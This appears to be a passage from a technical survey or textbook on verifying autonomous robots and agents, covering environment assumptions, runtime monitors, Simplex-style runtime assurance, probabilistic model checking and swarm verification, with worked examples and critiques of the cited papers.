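The two percepts here have four possible combinations. The agent may perceive `battery_critical` without `battery_low`, even though any charge below 5 is also below 20. When a technician replaces an almost empty battery with a full one, the engine removes `battery_low` first, and `battery_critical` remains until the engine reaches the last line. Ruling out this combination is therefore safe only if the agent can't read its percepts between the two commands. The verifier can determine this from the software, but no code can establish that drivers never press both pedals.

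### From believing to finding

Assumptions about the world don't have to go into the environment model. For the search robot, Dennis and colleagues added three after an unstructured check: the sensors are correct, the robot moves correctly, and the human stays still, say at (1,2). The robot finds the human if they are in the same square and the robot believes it sees the human. The proof that this happens is by contradiction and requires all three assumptions.

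1. If the robot ever believed it saw the human, they would be in the same square, because the sensors are correct. The robot would then have found the human. So it never believes it sees the human.
2. The model checker established that such a robot eventually believes it is at each square in turn, including (1,2).
3. Because its movement is correct, it really is at (1,2) at that moment.
4. The human is always at (1,2), so they are in the same square. Because the sensors are correct, the robot believes it sees the human, which contradicts step 1.

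If the human can move, step 4 fails. Suppose the robot starts at (0,0) and the human at (1,0). The robot marks (0,0) as empty and moves to (0,1). The human then steps into (0,0) and stays there while the robot visits the other squares, including (1,0). The sensors and motors work correctly, but the robot concludes that the area is empty and leaves.

A proof could rely on the weaker assumption that the human can move freely but never enters a square the robot has already marked as empty. When the robot reached the last unchecked square, it would have marked the other eight, so the human would have to be there. The model checker would instead have to show that the robot either sees a human or eventually reaches a square with all the others marked.

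In general, the checker proves φ for the agent, the verifier assumes ψ about the world, and ξ follows from a proof of (φ ∧ ψ) ⇒ ξ. Putting a motionless human into the environment program would have led to the same conclusion, but it would have hidden the assumption in the code.

Stating assumptions separately works only if the checker can finish the unstructured search and some useful φ holds in that search. If either condition fails, the verifier can write the assumptions into the property being checked, but this enlarges the property's automaton, as it did for the satellite's thrusters. The remaining option is to restrict the percepts.

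### One description for the checker and the monitor

Ferrando, Dennis, Ancona, Fisher and Mascardi restrict the percepts by describing the allowed sequences of events in a notation called *trace expressions*. Their tools use one trace expression to generate both the environment program for AJPF and a monitor that runs alongside the finished system. The monitor reports when the real percepts depart from the sequences the proof covers.

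In the following example, the driver accelerates only when it is safe. The example is adapted, with shorter names, from *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2021).

```
Unsafe = (bel(safe) : Safe)
         ∨ ((not_bel(safe) : ε) ∨ (not_bel(acc) : ε)) · Unsafe

Safe   = (bel(acc) : Both) ∨ (not_bel(safe) : Unsafe)
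         ∨ ((bel(safe) : ε) ∨ (not_bel(acc) : ε)) · Safe

Both   = (not_bel(acc) : Safe)
         ∨ ((bel(safe) : ε) ∨ (bel(acc) : ε)) · Both
```

The event `bel(safe)` occurs when the abstraction engine adds the belief `safe`, and `not_bel(safe)` occurs when the engine removes that belief. The belief `acc` means the driver is accelerating. A colon means "followed by", ∨ is a choice, ε is the empty sequence, and a dot joins two sequences. The last line of each definition covers events that change nothing, after which the same definition applies again.

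The monitor starts in `Unsafe`. When the engine adds `safe`, the monitor moves to `Safe`. If the driver then accelerates, the monitor moves to `Both`. If the driver accelerates while the monitor is in `Unsafe`, no option matches and the monitor reports a violation.

`Both` also has no option for `not_bel(safe)`. If the car ahead brakes while the driver is accelerating, the engine removes `safe` and the monitor reports a violation before the driver can react. The constraint therefore requires both that drivers are careful and that the road never becomes unsafe while a driver is accelerating. The second requirement is much less plausible and is easy to miss in the English version.

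Other operators combine constraints, interleave independent events and filter out irrelevant ones. Trace expressions can also describe some patterns that ordinary temporal logic can't, such as a rover dropping off exactly as many soil samples as it has collected. The monitor could check such a pattern exactly, but the model checker would need a looser approximation. *A New Syntax and Semantics for Probabilistic Trace Expressions* (2026) adds probabilities to the notation.

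Ferrando and colleagues also designed a simpler language, EAASL, because non-specialists found trace expressions difficult. A compiler translates EAASL into trace expressions. In EAASL the example above is one line, "when car believes driver_accelerates it believes safe". Other constraints specify that one event must come before another, or that an action causes a belief.

### The cruise control and rover studies

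The main test case was a cruise control agent with four percepts: it is safe to accelerate, the car is at the speed limit, the driver is braking, and the driver is accelerating. The property was that once the car has believed it is safe, it always eventually either believes it is safe again or is braking.

*Recognising Assumption Violations in Autonomous Systems Verification* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2018), a short paper, first reported the team's results. Both 2018 papers assumed that the driver accelerates only when it is safe and never presses both pedals. The 2021 paper replaced the assumption about the pedals with one about reaching the speed limit and added a simulation of the Curiosity rover patrolling four points on Mars.

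| Check | Unstructured model | Structured model |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, short paper of 2018 | 949 states, 18 min 55 s | 355 states, 4 min 45 s |
| Cruise control, full paper of 2018 | 4,906 states, 32 min 17 s | 1,677 states, 8 min 22 s |
| Cruise control, 2021 | 7,378 states, 12 min 7 s | 2,947 states, 4 min 33 s |
| Curiosity rover, 2021 | Ran out of memory | 10,438 states, 51 s |

The set-ups differ, so only figures in the same row are comparable. In each cruise control test, the constraints removed 60 to 66% of the states. For the rover, which had eight percepts and nine constraints, verification produced an answer only with the constraints.

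The team then changed the cruise control agent so that it never overrides the driver. The property is false for this agent in the unstructured model, because a driver who keeps accelerating in unsafe conditions prevents the car from braking. It is true in the structured model, which has no such drivers. When the team ran the agent in a motorway simulator and accelerated in unsafe conditions, the car crashed. The monitor reported the violation at the moment of the unsafe acceleration.

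The speed limit constraint in the 2021 paper shows how an assumption can go wrong. It requires the driver to accelerate before the car can believe it is at the speed limit. Ferrando and colleagues justify this by saying that the car must have accelerated to get there. But the agent's purpose is to reach the speed limit by itself, so the structured model leaves out every run in which it does so without the driver's help. A more sensible constraint would require either the driver or the agent to accelerate first, but EAASL would need to be extended to express it, because each of its "before" constraints names a single event.

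There may also be a mismatch between the two generated programs. The constraints in the 2018 papers allow 10 of the 16 combinations of percepts, but the full paper's printed rule for generating the environment program requires exactly one percept from each forbidden pair, which allows only four. That rule would exclude a driver pressing neither pedal, and the monitor would not report this case because the trace expression allows it. The error may be only in the printed rule, and the 2021 version doesn't have it. But both papers leave it to future work to prove that the generated environments match their trace expressions, and the method depends on that match.

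### Who validates the assumptions?

In this method the developer writes the constraints by hand and tests them against the real environment. If the monitor reports a violation during testing, the developer revises the constraint, checks the agent again and repeats the tests. Ferrando and colleagues hope this process will produce a "safe" abstraction, but tests without violations show only that the constraints held during those tests.

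The monitor also can't test every assumption. It receives the beliefs that the abstraction engine adds and removes, so a sensor that wrongly reports a clear road causes no violation. For the search robot, such a monitor couldn't establish that the sensors are correct without a second source of information about the human's location.

Developers could instead learn the constraints from logs of a system in use. Suppose a log contains 10,000 pedal readings, none with both pedals pressed. Even if the readings were independent, the log would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with both pedals being pressed in up to about 3 of every 10,000 readings. At that rate, a fleet would produce about 300 violations per million readings on average. Readings from one driver are far from independent, so the log is weaker evidence than 10,000 independent readings would be.

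Probabilities learned from limited data are almost certainly slightly wrong. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) treats monitoring as a statistical test of whether the model is correct, updated as observations arrive. If a log suggests that an aisle is blocked 30% of the time and the true figure is 31%, a sensitive enough test will eventually reject the model, but we already expected it to be slightly wrong. The paper therefore focuses on *robust* models, which allow for a range of probabilities, such as 25 to 35%.

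Physical quantities need a similar tolerance. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) uses a monitor to carry over guarantees from an abstract model to the driving software Autoware. Its experiments test how large the permitted deviations must be for the real controller to conform to the model, and whether the vehicle then gets close to its target. Engineers can therefore measure the model's accuracy. A larger tolerance should produce fewer alarms but generally supports a weaker guarantee.

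Another approach is to derive the assumptions from the proof. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues do this for systems that perceive through neural networks, which are too large to analyse easily and usually have no formal specification. Engineers can then see what a proof requires of the network, but they still need evidence that the network meets the requirement.

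### What should happen after a violation?

A violation means the system is in a situation the proof doesn't cover, which isn't always dangerous. Ferrando and colleagues note that a driver who presses both pedals may do no harm, and they leave separating dangerous violations from acceptable ones to later work. A car that treated every violation as an emergency might brake hard on a motorway for no reason.

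A fast monitor may also give its warning too late. The cruise control monitor takes about half a millisecond per event, but if the driver needs two seconds to take over, a car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 60 metres in that time. The rover's trace expression set no time limit for opening the mast, so when the team made the mast fail to open, the monitor reported the failure only when the rover performed its next action.

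*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) therefore recommends that, along with the assumption and the rule for detecting its failure, developers specify the response, its deadline and who is responsible for resolving the event. The monitor can also fail, for example by using outdated information, so the system needs some local protection that works without the monitor.

The response to a failed assumption needs its own verification, since the agent's plans may never have been checked in that situation. One option is a simple fallback controller that only stops the car. With few percepts and decisions, it could be small enough to check in an unstructured model, so its proof wouldn't rely on the failed assumption.

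A violated assumption about the environment also affects the case for using the system at all. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) criticises the common practice of separating assurance during development from assurance during operation, because the resulting arguments can't adapt to changes. If drivers regularly press both pedals, for instance, a developer who assumed they wouldn't has to repeat the check without that assumption, even if no car has crashed.

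## What can a monitor catch while the system is running?

A monitor can check a robot's requirements as well as the assumptions behind a proof. It needs only a property and a stream of events, so it can check programs too large for a model checker. The difficulty is that temporal logic describes infinite runs, and a monitor has only the beginning of one.

### Three verdicts

The usual solution is to allow three verdicts. A property is *satisfied* if it will be true however the run continues, *violated* if it will be false however the run continues, and *undecided* otherwise. Bollig (2026) proves in *Runtime Verification* that the first two verdicts are permanent.

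Take the requirement that after an obstacle report, the robot stops within two steps. Writing ◯ for "at the next step", this is

□(obstacle → ◯(stopped ∨ ◯ stopped))

One way to monitor it is *formula progression*, which Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026) formalise in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*. After each step, the monitor replaces the formula with what the rest of the run must satisfy. In the table, φ stands for the whole formula above.

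| Step | Obstacle report | Robot | What the rest of the run must satisfy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | moving | φ |
| 2 | yes | moving | (stopped ∨ ◯ stopped) ∧ φ |
| 3 | no | moving | stopped ∧ φ |
| 4, passing run | no | stopped | φ |
| 4, failing run | no | moving | false |

The failing run gets the verdict "violated" at step 4. The passing run is still undecided because the robot could ignore the next obstacle. No finite run can get the verdict "satisfied" for this property.

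A second obstacle report at step 3 would leave stopped ∧ (stopped ∨ ◯ stopped) ∧ φ. This simplifies to stopped ∧ φ, because a robot that meets the earlier deadline also meets the later one. The monitor therefore needs only four states, one for each different formula in the last column. Without simplification, the formula would keep growing. Amjad and colleagues point out that simplification also affects the monitor's verdicts. For example, ◯ docked ∨ ◯ ¬docked is true of every run, but a monitor that does not simplify it to true reports "undecided" until it receives the next step.

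A developer can also build the whole monitor in advance, using a method summarised in *Four-valued monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2020). The method starts from two Büchi automata, one for the property and one for its negation. If the first automaton accepts no continuation of the run, the verdict is "violated", and if the second accepts none, the verdict is "satisfied". The monitor can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula, according to *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (2025). But most of the computation happens before deployment, and the monitor then makes just one state transition per event.

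### Properties that no monitor can decide

Some properties stay undecided forever. Amjad and colleagues give the example □(request → ◇ answer), meaning that every request is eventually answered. After any finite run, this property could still turn out false if requests keep arriving and no more answers come, or true if answers keep coming. The same argument applies to the warehouse robot's □(battery_low → ◇ docked), so a monitor for it would never report anything useful.

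A monitor can detect that a required action hasn't happened if the requirement includes a deadline. For example, if a robot must dock within 600 steps of a low battery warning, the monitor can report a violation once 600 steps have passed without docking. However, someone has to choose the deadline. A short deadline causes alarms when the robot is merely slow, and a long one delays the report of a real failure.

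A monitor can decide other properties only on some runs. Suppose a robot must either pass a self-test at the next step or report its position infinitely often. Passing the test satisfies the property immediately, but if the robot fails, no later event can settle whether the property holds. A common definition of *monitorable* excludes such properties by requiring that a verdict remain possible after every finite run. Bollig shows that an algorithm can check before deployment whether a property meets this requirement. Even then, the monitor may never reach a verdict, as when the property is that a robot always stops for obstacles and the robot always does.

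A monitor can instead give provisional verdicts by evaluating the formula as if the run had just ended. An unanswered request then makes the property "presumably violated" until the answer arrives. Amjad and colleagues warn that these verdicts carry no guarantee. Provisional verdicts are particularly unsuitable for blocking messages, because a monitor that rejected every presumed violation would reject each request before anyone could answer it.

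### Monitors on robots and aircraft

Many robots run on the Robot Operating System (ROS), in which separate programs exchange messages on named channels or call one another's services. ROSMonitoring adds monitors that intercept chosen messages and pass them to a separate program, the oracle, which checks them against a specified property. The monitors can then log violations or block the messages that cause them.

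In *ROSMonitoring 2.0*, Ghaffari Saadat, Dennis and colleagues (2024) tested an extended version of ROSMonitoring on the battery system of a fire-fighting drone. The battery reports its charge 25 times a second. A supervisor program classifies the charge as healthy, low or critical, and calls a service to change a warning light when the class changes. One property the monitor checked was that each status message matches the charge it is based on.

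Status messages often reached the monitor before the corresponding battery readings, which caused false alarms in every run. The researchers made the monitor hold messages until it had at least one from every source, then release the one with the earliest timestamp. This removed all the wrong verdicts, but light changes were rare, so other messages piled up while the monitor waited for the next light change. The second light change came at the 60th battery reading. At 25 readings a second, the earliest messages had by then waited about 2.4 seconds, which would be far too long for a monitor meant to prevent a collision.

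Holding messages back can also cause a deadlock. If the monitor blocks a battery reading until a light request arrives, and the supervisor sends that request only after receiving the reading, both wait forever. Ghaffari Saadat and colleagues had to restructure the supervisor to avoid this.

Without reordering, the monitor appeared to have a negligible effect on the time to answer a light request. Tests on a simulated inspection rover had similar results. *Extending Attack-Fault Trees with Runtime Verification* (2022) reports overhead that was close to zero and stayed almost constant as the rover visited more waypoints. *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (2022) also reports negligible overhead, but only for monitors that detect violations without blocking anything.

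Aircraft software has stricter limits on time and memory. Perez warns in *Runtime Verification with Copilot and Ogma* that a slow or faulty monitor could itself endanger a mission. NASA's Copilot deals with this by generating small C programs from short specifications. A thermostat monitor, for example, averages the last five temperatures and calls one function when the average is below 18°C and another when it is above 21°C. The C program stores the readings in an array of fixed size, so its memory use can't grow. According to the project's page on Hackage, an archive of Haskell software, the generated code runs in constant memory and time.

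Scott, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*, describe a tool that proves that each C program Copilot generates behaves as its specification requires. The tool proves that the specification's data match the program's memory at the start and that every step preserves the match, so both trigger the same functions with the same values at every step. It took just under a year to build and exposed several bugs in Copilot, including memory errors and a sign function that returned 1 instead of 0 when given zero. The proof covers C code compiled without optimisation, so users who optimise the code for the aircraft must trust the compiler to preserve its behaviour.

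Monitors checked in this way have flown on drones at NASA's Langley Research Center, where they warned of dangerous mode changes, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal. For these flights, Scott and colleagues supported the monitors' time and memory limits with randomised tests and measurements, not a proof.

The R2U2 monitor runs on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip with configurable circuits, so it doesn't compete with the flight software for processor time. It checks formulas with explicit time limits, such as "within two seconds". *A Survey of Challenges for Runtime Verification from Advanced Application Domains* (2018) describes an installation on an unmanned aircraft in which R2U2 used an FPGA already on board and only read the traffic on the system bus, so the engineers didn't have to add hardware or modify the flight software. *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off*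 (2020) describes a similar hardware monitor for the unmanned aircraft superARTIS.

### Events the monitor doesn't receive

The obstacle monitor, like a monitor for environment assumptions, can't detect a sensor's mistakes, such as a pallet that the camera misses. It can also lack information from inside the agent. For the inspection rover, the researchers had to modify the agent so that it published its beliefs about its location before ROSMonitoring could check them.

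Sometimes a monitor can infer a hidden event from its effects. Bollig's examples can be adapted to a robot that sends a "ready" signal at every step and may develop a fault that the monitor can't observe directly:

- If the signal always changes to "recovery" two steps after a fault, the monitor can detect every fault within two steps.
- If the signal always changes eventually, but with no limit on the delay, the monitor can detect every fault but can't guarantee when.
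- If the signal never changes, no monitor can detect the fault.

Given a model of the robot, a model checker can determine in advance whether every fault will eventually be detectable.

A monitor may also receive an event but be unable to classify it. Suppose a robot must never touch a person, and the monitor registers a contact but can't tell whether it was with a person or a box. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) adds verdicts for such situations. After this contact, the monitor can never establish that the property is satisfied, although a later contact that is clearly with a person could still violate it. The appropriate verdict is "unknown, but will never be satisfied". Unlike a plain "undecided", this gives an operator a reason to investigate.

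### Predicting a violation

An ordinary monitor treats every continuation of a run as possible. A *predictive monitor* uses a model of the system to rule some out, so it can reach a verdict earlier. At step 3 of the failing run above, the robot had one step left to stop. If the model shows that a robot at that speed needs at least two steps to stop, the monitor can report the violation then.

A model can also let a monitor confirm a safety property. Suppose a robot carries one box and must never drop it. Without a model, the monitor can't reach a verdict unless the robot drops the box. With a model that rules out dropping a box after delivery, the monitor can confirm the property once the robot delivers the box. But if the model is wrong, the monitor can confirm a property that the robot later violates.

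Ferrando (2025) argues in *Watchdogs and Oracles* that autonomous systems need this kind of anticipation because proofs made before deployment usually assume complete and accurate models. He proposes using a language model to suggest how a run is likely to continue. A language model trained on driving logs might predict braking when a pedestrian is near a crossing, and a formally constructed monitor would then estimate the risk of a violation. If the predictions were unreliable, the monitor would ignore them and return to its ordinary verdicts.

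The paper sets out a research programme and reports no experiments. Ferrando claims that returning to ordinary verdicts means correctness is never compromised, but this requires a way to recognise bad predictions in time. A car that has already braked hard for a predicted violation can't undo the braking. He acknowledges that querying a language model may take longer than a vehicle can wait.

### From detection to protection

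An alarm can come too late to prevent a violation, so the *Simplex architecture*, developed in the 1990s, acts before one occurs. A complex controller normally runs the system, and a switch transfers control to a simple, verified fallback controller while recovery is still possible.

*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives a rule for a common version of the switch. In each control cycle, the switch predicts the next state that the complex controller's command would produce. If that state is in a set R of recoverable states, the switch passes the command on. Otherwise, it sends the fallback's command instead.

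Suppose a robot drives towards a wall at 2 metres per second, can brake at 2 metres per second squared, and receives ten commands a second. It needs 1 metre to stop. At 1.15 metres from the wall, another cycle at full speed would bring it to 0.95 metres, which is outside R. The switch therefore brakes immediately, and the robot stops 15 centimetres from the wall.

To prove that this works in general, a verifier has to establish four things:

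1. Every state in R is safe.
2. From any state in R, the fallback keeps the system in R.
3. The switch passes on a command only if the next state will be in R.
4. The switch and the fallback run correctly in every cycle.

If the system starts in R, by induction it stays there whatever the complex controller does, so the complex controller needs no proof.

The third condition has to allow for measurement errors. If the robot's sensor overestimates distances by 10 centimetres, the switch predicts 1.05 metres instead of 0.95 and lets the command through. By the next cycle, the robot can't stop in time. The fourth condition can fail even if the code is correct. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that an operating system fault can crash the switch or the fallback, and the original Simplex design doesn't protect against this.

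The fallback also has to suit the vehicle, since an aircraft can't just stop. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains that the fallback in the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) is a predefined manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls up.

The second condition can be hard to prove for a more capable fallback. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks during operation. Broadly, the system always keeps a sequence of already checked commands, and accepts a new command only if another safe sequence is available afterwards. In the paper's simulations, groups of F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks avoided collisions, even though the networks occasionally issued unsafe commands. The guarantee still depends on an accurate model of how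 the aircraft move and on the checks finishing in time.

ASTM International's standard practice F3269, first published in 2017, applies the Simplex idea to aircraft functions that are too complex to assure by conventional methods. The developer surrounds such a function with a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions, and assures these simpler parts to the level that the risk requires. The argument for safety then rests on these parts instead of on the complex function.

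A system can pass a monitor's safety checks and still fail at its task. A warehouse robot that keeps braking and taking detours may never hit anything but run out of power before it reaches the dock. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) argues that existing filters mostly protect local safety, such as avoiding collisions and staying on the road. Its framework also checks whether each high-level command leaves the vehicle able to reach its remaining checkpoints, stay out of restricted areas and keep within its remaining budget.

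## How are chance and large groups of robots verified?

If a robot's gripper sometimes slips, a verifier can't prove that the robot always delivers its load, but can use a probabilistic model to calculate how likely it is to fail. Verifiers often apply such models to swarms, which are groups of simple and usually identical robots. Swarm designers expect some robots to fail and mainly want to know how the group will perform.

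### Calculating a probability

A *discrete-time Markov chain* consists of states and a probability for each possible step between them. These probabilities depend only on the current state. Suppose a warehouse robot can try up to three times to grasp a box, and each attempt succeeds with probability 0.9. The chain has three states for the attempts, one for success and one for failure. The robot fails only if all three attempts fail, which has probability 0.1³ = 0.001.

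A *Markov decision process* (MDP) also includes choices that have no probability, such as which of two plans an agent selects. A *scheduler* is a rule for making these choices. Each scheduler turns the MDP into a Markov chain, and different schedulers can lead to different answers. Verifiers therefore ask for the greatest or smallest probability over all schedulers. For example, the greatest probability of a collision within 100 steps is

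Pmax=? [◇≤100 collision]

If this number is low enough, the robot is safe enough however the choices turn out. The model checkers PRISM and Storm can compute it by *value iteration*, which starts from the case where no steps are left and works backwards.

Suppose the robot is in a busy aisle and can either drive or creep. In each step, driving takes it out of the aisle with probability 0.50 and causes a collision with probability 0.02. Creeping takes it out with probability 0.10 and causes a collision with probability 0.01. Otherwise the robot stays in the aisle. If x is the greatest collision probability with k steps left, then the greatest collision probability with k + 1 steps left is the larger of 0.02 + 0.48x for driving and 0.01 + 0.89x for creeping.

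| Steps left | Driving | Creeping | Greatest probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0200 | 0.0100 | 0.0200 |
| 2 | 0.0296 | 0.0278 | 0.0296 |
| 3 | 0.0342 | 0.0363 | 0.0363 |
| 100 | 0.0636 | 0.0909 | 0.0909 |

Driving is the more dangerous choice with one or two steps left, but with more steps left creeping is worse because it keeps the robot in the aisle longer. Taking the smaller value each time gives the lowest achievable risk, 0.0385 for 100 steps, so the robot's choices can more than double its risk.

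The scheduler that achieves the lowest risk is also a plan the robot could follow. *Synthesising Robust Controllers for Robot Collectives with Recurrent Tasks* (2024) uses PRISM in this way to plan for robots that clean a building and recharge between rooms. Its models are partially observable MDPs, in which a robot has to choose its actions without knowing the full state.

Some queries have no step limit, such as the probability of ever colliding. Lomuscio and Pirovano (2019) note in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Probabilistic Swarm Systems* that such queries only require considering schedulers that always make the same choice in the same state. Value iteration usually continues until the numbers almost stop changing, which can happen before they are accurate. If the robot stays where it is with probability 0.9999 in each step, the remaining error can be about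 10,000 times the last change. PRISM and Storm therefore also offer methods that compute a lower and an upper bound on the answer.

### Where do the probabilities come from?

If the gripper succeeds with probability 0.8 instead of 0.9, the robot fails with probability 0.2³ = 0.008, which is eight times as high. The checker's arithmetic is correct in both cases. Telling the two grippers apart takes a lot of data. If engineers test a gripper 50 times and it succeeds 45 times, the 95% confidence interval for its success probability is about 0.78 to 0.97. Over that interval, the probability of three failures in a row ranges from about 0.01 down to 0.00004.

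An *interval model*, like the robust models used in monitoring, gives each step a range of probabilities. During value iteration, the checker uses the worst probability in the range, just as it uses the worst action. If the success probability is between 0.8 and 0.9, the checker calculates that the robot fails with probability between 0.001 and 0.008.

The calculation also assumes that one failed attempt doesn't make the next more likely to fail. Suppose half the boxes are easy to grasp, with success probability 0.98, and half are hard, with 0.82. The average for a first attempt is still 0.9, but the robot now fails three times with probability 0.0029. After one failure the box is probably hard, so the chance of success falls to about 0.84, and after two failures to 0.82. The interval model covers this case because the success probabilities for all three attempts are between 0.8 and 0.9.

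The original estimate doesn't cover a warehouse where one box in ten is stuck to the shelf and the rest always come free. The first attempt still succeeds with probability 0.9, but every retry after a failure also fails. The robot therefore fails with probability 0.1, a hundred times the original estimate. Engineers could detect this by recording repeated attempts on the same box, but not by testing each box once.

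Simulations are another source of probabilities, and their level of detail affects the results. *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (2024) uses PRISM to analyse how likely robots are to block a fire exit. A robot was in the critical zone in 14 of the model's states (7%) with data from a low-fidelity simulation, and in 46 (23%) with high-fidelity data.

### From an agent program to a probabilistic model

AJPF must explore an agent program's executions before it can export a model to PRISM. *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (Izzo, Qu and Veres, 2018) describes the Limited Instruction Set Agent (LISA) design. A script translates LISA programs directly into PRISM's language in tens of milliseconds.

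LISA is based on Jason but has a simpler reasoning cycle. Jason handles one event and executes one action per cycle, so a model must include the waiting events and intentions. LISA handles every new event and advances every active plan in each cycle. Its state consists of the agent's beliefs, its latest events and a counter for each plan.

The agent's only remaining choice is which plan to use when several apply to the same event. Izzo and colleagues prove that any LISA program can be converted into an MDP if the probabilities of its percepts and action outcomes are known. They also say that it can be converted into a Markov chain if its plans all have different triggering conditions. Strictly, the conditions for plans that share a trigger must also exclude each other, because two different conditions can be true at once.

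The example is an uncrewed boat that surveys an area for mines. If it misses a spot, it can go back to that spot immediately or at the end of the mission. If the sea gets too rough, it waits for instructions from operators. In the model, there is a 0.6 probability that they tell it to continue and a 0.4 probability that they tell it to abort. The query was for the smallest probability of completing the mission within 100 steps.

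| Version | States | Time to build the model | Time to answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDP | 270,268 | 38.1 s | 1.9 s | 0.636 |
| Markov chain | 157,072 | 38.1 s | 2.1 s | 0.639 |

Removing the choice between plans reduced the number of states but saved no time. Izzo and colleagues suggest this is because PRISM stores a model as a decision diagram, whose size depends more on the model's logical structure than on its number of states. They report only the smallest probability for the MDP, so the results don't show how much the boat could gain by choosing well.

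Since building the model takes most of the time, the boat could build it in advance and query it during the mission. Izzo and colleagues propose that the agent could add the answers to its beliefs or use them to select the plan with the highest probability of success. The MDP already allows every plan the agent might select this way, so the minimum calculated before the mission still applies. Two seconds per query is fast enough for deciding whether to revisit a missed spot, but not for avoiding a collision.

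### A model of every robot

Verifiers can model a swarm by modelling each robot separately and then combining the models. Dixon, Winfield and colleagues did this in *Towards Temporal Verification of Swarm Robotic Systems* (2012) for the *alpha algorithm*, which is designed to keep a swarm together using only short-range radio. Each robot moves forward and counts the robots within range. If the count falls below a threshold α, the robot turns round. When it has enough neighbours again, it makes a random 90-degree turn so that the swarm doesn't collapse into one spot.

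The team used NuSMV, a model checker that does not handle probabilities, to check whether every robot satisfies □◇connected, meaning that no robot stays cut off forever. On a 5 by 5 grid with four directions and two modes of movement, a robot has 5 × 5 × 4 × 2 = 200 states. Two robots have 40,000 joint states and three have 8 million. Earlier simulation studies typically used 40 robots, which would have 800⁴⁰, or about 10¹¹⁶, joint states on a 10 by 10 grid.

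The property failed in every case when the robots took turns, or when one could take any finite number of steps before another moved. When they all moved at once, it held for two robots but failed for three. Checking two robots took under a second, while checking three took up to an hour on the smallest grid and longer on larger ones. One counterexample has α = 1 and a radio range of one square.

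1. Robots 1 and 2 head north together, while robot 3, beside them, heads south.
2. After one step, robot 3 is two squares behind robot 1 and out of range, so it turns round.
3. Robots 1 and 2 still have each other as neighbours, so they keep going. Robot 3 follows at the same speed and stays two squares behind forever.

This matches a flaw that the algorithm's designer had already documented. Dixon and colleagues reproduced the failure in a simulator, and it persisted when they doubled the radio range or raised α to 2. They also proved that many such failures on a small grid carry over to any larger one.

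They concluded that moving all the robots at once was the most realistic model, because real robots travel at nearly the same speed and check their connections several times per movement. The other models let one robot make moves before another could react. This judgement is reasonable, but it weakens the positive result for two robots, because real robots never move exactly in step and may do things that the model leaves out.

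The property also becomes too weak for larger swarms. Four robots could split into two pairs that never meet again, and each robot would still count as connected.

### Counting robots instead

If the robots are identical, a model can count how many are in each state instead of tracking each one. Konur, Dixon and Fisher used this approach in *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Swarm Behaviours* (2010) to model robots that search for food and carry it to a nest. At any moment, each robot is searching, grabbing food, depositing it, returning without food or resting. Ignoring timers, 100 robots have 5¹⁰⁰ joint states, or about 10⁷⁰, but only about 4.6 million combinations of the five totals. However, the totals don't show where any robot is, so this model could not detect that one had become separated.

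Konur and colleagues also replaced the random number of robots moving between states with the average, rounded to a whole number. If 20 robots are searching and each has a 10% chance of finding food in the next step, exactly two find food in the model. In a real swarm, there would be a 12% chance that none did.

One paper used PRISM to check swarms of 100 to 500 robots over 10,000 seconds. With a constant food supply, a swarm gained energy if each searching robot's chance of finding food in a step was above 0.5, and lost energy if it was below that. In a second scenario, this chance fell by 0.1 every 1,000 seconds, and PRISM verified that the swarm's energy never fell more than 5% below its initial level. The paper gives no running times.

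The researchers also used PRISM to calculate the probability that a swarm with a constant food supply always has at least its initial energy after the first 2,000 seconds. They let the number of robots range from 100 to 500 and the chance of finding food from 0 to 1, and PRISM returned 0.59. Because the model works with averages, this is probably the share of settings in which the swarm keeps its energy, rather than the chance that a particular swarm does so, which an operator would want to know.

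In a 2015 talk, *Verifying Properties of Robot Swarms*, Dixon reported that the counting model gave results similar to those of the original foraging study when it used the same settings. The model left out collision avoidance, which could matter in a crowded swarm.

### When a small swarm settles every larger one

Proving a property for swarms of up to 500 robots doesn't prove it for a swarm of 501. No algorithm can decide, for every swarm design and property, whether the property holds at all sizes. Sangnier, Sznajder and colleagues (2017), in *Parameterized Verification of Algorithms for Oblivious Robots on a Ring*, study robots that move around a ring of any size. They show that an algorithm can always decide safety properties if the robots move in step, but not if they move asynchronously.

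Some designs have a *cut-off*, a swarm size whose results also hold for every larger swarm. In *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2015) look for a cut-off using the steps below, which are for a property of a single robot.

1. Model one robot in full, and represent all the others only by the set of states that at least one of them is in. This model is finite and over-approximates every larger swarm, so if the property holds here, it holds for all of them.
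2. If it fails, the failure may be a false alarm. Compare a swarm of c robots with a model that has c − 1 full robots and the same summary of the rest, for c = 2, 3 and so on. If the swarm can reproduce all the behaviour in the model that matters to the property, c is a cut-off.
3. Check every swarm of up to c robots.

The method requires identical robots and a finite environment, and the property being checked can't refer to the next time step. Extra robots must not be able to block an action that all robots have to take together. Some swarms have no cut-off, and for them the method's second step never ends.

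For the alpha algorithm on a 5 by 5 grid, without collision avoidance, the tool took about nine minutes to find a cut-off of three. It then took 15 seconds to show that the property fails for three robots and therefore, because of the cut-off, for every larger swarm. A direct check of seven robots timed out.

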